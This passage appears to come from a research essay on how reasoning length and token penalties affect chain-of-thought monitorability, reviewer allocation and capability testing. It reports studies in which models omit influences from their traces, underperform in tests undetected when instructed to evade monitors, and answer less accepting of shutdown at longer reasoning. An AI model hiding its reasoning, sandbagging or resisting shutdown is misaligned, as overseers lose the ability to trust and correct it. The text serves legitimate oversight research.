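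Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's decisions on similar cases. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 70% accuracy without the trace to 79% with it is a gain of 30%. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B trained with L1, it fell from 38% to about 21%. Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. The original Olmo model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range. The L1-trained model, at its middle target, did so in 91% of runs, and it also predicted diabetes in a quarter of runs for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. An overseer can therefore fail to predict a model's next answer even when the trace accurately describes what usually influences its answers.

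Other tests of length penalties have had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found a reduction in toy tasks. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports an improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a penalty on longer correct responses, then planted hints in 5,000 general-knowledge questions. The more the penalty had shortened the model's traces, the more often they mentioned that the answer depended on the hint. Shorter traces were already more likely to mention this before the penalty, but that tendency explained only about 41% of the improvement under the strongest penalty.

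The results depend on how candour is defined. An earlier study reported a decline, but it counted any mention of the hint as candid. Feron and the co-author got similar results when they used that definition. Their own definition excludes traces that mention a professor's opinion and then promise to ignore it, which the earlier study would have counted as candid.

Penalizing wordiness can remove some kinds of text faster than others. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), such a penalty cut words that signal reflection from 7.3 to 0.6 per mathematics response in a version of the model meant for direct answers. Relative to length, those words fell from 0.75 to 0.21 per thousand characters. This matters for monitors that look for expressions of doubt.

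### Necessary traces that leave things out

The forecast is also that reasoning should survive where the model needs it. But even when a model needs a trace to reach its answer, it may not need to write down everything that influences that answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four models on hard problems such as medical diagnosis. It counts a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without reasoning.

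They then estimated the minimum share of right answers that a detail in the prompt influenced. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 40% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 30% when it doesn't. The detail must then have influenced at least 10 of every 40 right answers, or 25%. If fewer than 25% of the traces behind those answers mention its influence, some traces omit an influence that was present.

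On one diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues found that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a trace, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. For example, a model might need its trace to interpret laboratory values but take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it. These omissions fit the forecast for single sentences better than the forecast for whole tasks. The study did not vary the penalty per token, so it doesn't show that such a penalty causes the omissions.

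Harder tasks don't reliably bring more visible reasoning either. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found lower monitorability on harder tasks in two small reasoning models. This seems to contradict the forecast, but most of their tests planted a hint, which a model can copy without reasoning however hard the question is. Training data also had a large effect, which a theory of effort doesn't predict. Among models trained without instruction-following tasks, the best average score was 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and 0.42 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Adding a final stage of training on such tasks raised these scores to 0.64 and 0.57.

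The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, when instructed to evade monitors, can deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Bounded optimality would predict that limit. But according to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Output length is only a rough measure of how much reasoning a task requires, so both statements could be right. Neither statement links the decline in monitorability to a token price.

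A direct test would train copies of one model with different penalties per reasoning token, then compare their traces on tasks the model can do without reasoning and tasks it can't. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that would suit this test, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. As the penalty rises, coverage should fall first on the tasks the model can do without reasoning.

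### Longer reasoning and worse answers

More reasoning can also change what a model does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions on which longer reasoning might hurt performance. One type says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits you have. To compare reasoning lengths, the researchers asked for more or less reasoning. They also sampled five responses to each question without specifying a length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

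Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer, both when the researchers asked for longer reasoning and when length varied without such a request. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but there was no similar fall when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. A response may be long because the model has already gone wrong, so R1's result is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors. The Opus result is stronger evidence, although an instruction such as "ultrathink" may also suggest that the question is harder than it looks.

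Extra reasoning can mislead a model, as it did in a task with real data. Models had to predict students' grades from their habits, and study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

On the fruit question, an optimal thinker would stop early because the first answer is nearly always right. The extra reasoning is therefore a mistake under bounded optimality, but the theory doesn't predict that irrelevant statements will turn a right answer into a wrong one. One such failure also doesn't show that a model falls short of bounded optimality, since questions like this may have been rare in training.

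The theory is even less informative about conduct. Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of safety questions, one of which is about whether the model minds being switched off. As reasoning lengthened, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71–72% for R1. The researchers singled out this set because its trend was clear, while most results on the other sets were flat or noisy, so Sonnet's change isn't typical. The answers are also only statements about an imagined situation. A theory of how long models think can't predict that two models will move in opposite directions. An overseer needs to test a model at every reasoning length that users will be able to choose.

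### Longer reasoning and less consistent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or differently on each run. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

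For software tasks, this measure has a simple meaning. Suppose that a model's code passes a certain test with probability q, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is squared bias and q(1 − q) is variance. Therefore

error-incoherence = q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q

On a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. A high value means most failures occur on tests the model passes in other runs.

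Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and sorted the questions by average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on science questions, software repairs and multiple-choice safety questions.

The worked example predicts the opposite, that failures become more consistent as reasoning gets longer. At the best effort, the chance of success is 1 − cτ. As τ goes from 1 to 37, the best effort rises from 4,600 to 37,000 tokens, while error-incoherence falls from 99% to 63%. But the example leaves out errors that more reasoning can't correct. If a model has a fact wrong and so answers some questions quickly and always incorrectly, short traces will go with consistent failures, as the experiments found. Bounded optimality is compatible with either pattern, so it predicts neither unless we know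 more about why the model fails.

Natural length and requested length again gave different results. Among responses to the same question, those longer than the median had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones but similar accuracy. Asking for a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A trace unusually long for its question therefore looks like a symptom of uncertainty, and an overseer can use it as a warning without a theory of optimal effort. Averaging several answers also helps. With o4-mini, it reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias.

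Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that consistent error could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. Error-incoherence is only the share of a model's error that is inconsistent, so a model can have high error-incoherence and still make some dangerous errors every time.

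### Token caps in capability tests

Overseers also test models for dangerous capabilities, and a token cap can make a model look less capable than it is. On a task with τ = 10, a model succeeds 39% of the time with 5,000 tokens, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. A score at one cap doesn't show how much the success rate would rise with more tokens.

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of tasks with 10,000 tokens each. A tenth of the tasks may be easy for it and the rest impossible, in which case a larger budget won't help. Or every task may have τ = 95, in which case the model would solve 65% of them with 100,000 tokens each. Running the test at 20,000 tokens as well would help distinguish these cases, because the score would stay at 10% in the first and rise to 19% in the second.

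A curve can flatten for reasons other than a limit on ability. *s1* (2025), an early study of reasoning budgets, notes that its methods eventually level off or stop working because of problems controlling length or limits on how much text the model can take in. An evaluator should therefore check why extra tokens stopped helping.

Removing the cap may not be enough if the model decides when to stop. In the worked example, the problem with τ = 100 is not worth attempting at the original reward, but at ten times that reward the best effort is 230 thousand tokens, which gives a 90% chance of success. A test the model treated as unimportant could therefore miss an ability the model would use when more was at stake.

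The evidence that models respond to stakes is weak, so this danger is more theoretical than the effect of the effort setting. For example, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.6-luna on AIME only at low effort would have seriously underestimated it. Evaluators can avoid this mistake without the theory by testing at several budgets and settings and checking that the extra successes don't come from looking up the answer. When testing is limited, the theory suggests focusing on tasks where the success rate is still rising.

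### Reviewers with a queue

Developers can use AI models to review code or other models' transcripts, and a reviewer may have to check many items under one budget. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, models mostly worked through exam questions in the printed order and gave little weight to point values. If they review the same way, they may neglect an important item near the end of the queue, even if it is labelled as such. This is an inference from mathematics exams, and review may differ because a reviewer can sometimes tell at a glance that an item is harmless.

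A reviewer that uses its whole budget on the first few items can be much less likely to find a flaw than one that divides the budget evenly. Suppose that one of twenty items contains a flaw, that the chance of finding it after t tokens on that item is 1 − e^(−t/τ), and that the total budget is 10τ tokens. A reviewer that uses 2τ tokens on each of the first five items finds a randomly placed flaw 22% of the time, and never finds one in the last item. If each item gets its own prompt and τ/2 tokens, the reviewer finds the flaw 39% of the time, wherever it is.

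If finding any flaw takes at least τ tokens, however, the equal split finds nothing, and the overseer should choose the riskiest items and give each enough tokens. In either case, the overseer can set the allocation outside the model. Bounded optimality is useful for deciding how to divide the budget, but the reviewer's habit of working through items in order better predicts what it will do if left alone.

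Feron and the co-author have a small result that bears more directly on review. They gave Qwen3-4B a 2,500-token text with one misspelt word and asked it to count the errors. The original model was right 94% of the time, usually by checking word by word. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the failures, it had checked paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. With about 100 trials per model, a difference this large could arise by chance, though not often. Telling the model to work step by step restored word-by-word checking.

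Trading some accuracy for a much shorter check may be optimal under the training penalty, but it doesn't suit an overseer who needs every error found.

### Forecasting token use before a run

A theory of effort should forecast token use best. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their own token use on 500 software repairs. Each model could inspect the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a repair. The researchers compared the estimates with records of four actual runs per task.

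The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for about 15% of the variation between tasks. All eight models forecast too few tokens. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on its forecasts as on the repairs, GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many, and two older Claude models used more than twice as many.

Human judgements of difficulty did not predict token use well either. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a professional developer, and these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

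Token use cannot be forecast exactly, because it varies between runs of the same model on the same task. The longest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. If the variation is roughly lognormal, a twofold range means that a forecaster who knew the typical token use for each task would still be off by about a quarter on average.

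The way agents work makes errors grow. Each call to the model includes the whole history so far, so if every round adds a tokens, the total input after n rounds is

a·n(n + 1)/2

A model that expects 40 rounds and takes 50 underestimates the number of rounds by 20% but the input tokens by 36%, because each round rereads the history. This may be one reason all but one of the models forecast input less accurately than output. Rereading the history made up most of the cost of Sonnet 4.5's repairs, so a token price that applies only to written reasoning would miss most of the cost of such runs.

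A model's past token use may be a more useful guide to its future use than its own forecast. The models ranked in much the same order of token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that all of them failed. Bai and colleagues don't compare the self-forecasts with each model's average. An average can't identify which tasks will use the most tokens, but it could be closer to actual use than forecasts that are consistently far too low. Scaling up each forecast by the model's usual shortfall would combine the two kinds of information.

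Updating the forecast during the run should also help. *TokenCast* (2026) distinguishes forecasts made before an agent starts from forecasts of its remaining use, which are revised after each call. The second kind is better suited to a stopping rule, because the value of continuing depends on the work still to come.

None of these forecasts tests bounded optimality, because none derives token use from a success curve and a price. It is unclear whether anyone has estimated a token price from a model's behaviour on one task and used it to predict effort on another. With measured success curves, the calculation is simple. Suppose that a model uses 6 thousand tokens on problems with τ = 2. With a reward of 1, this implies a price of

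c = (1/2)·e^(−6/2) ≈ 0.025 per thousand tokens

A rival rule might say that the model always uses three times τ. Both rules fit the first task exactly, but they make very different forecasts for harder ones:

| Difficulty τ | Forecast from the fitted price (thousand tokens) | Forecast from the fixed multiple (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | 24 |
| 20 | 14 | 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 150 |

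The experimenter would have to publish both forecasts before running the harder tasks, along with a third based on the reasoning model's average output length on similar problems. If the fitted bounded-optimality model didn't predict effort better than that average, an overseer would have no practical reason to use it.
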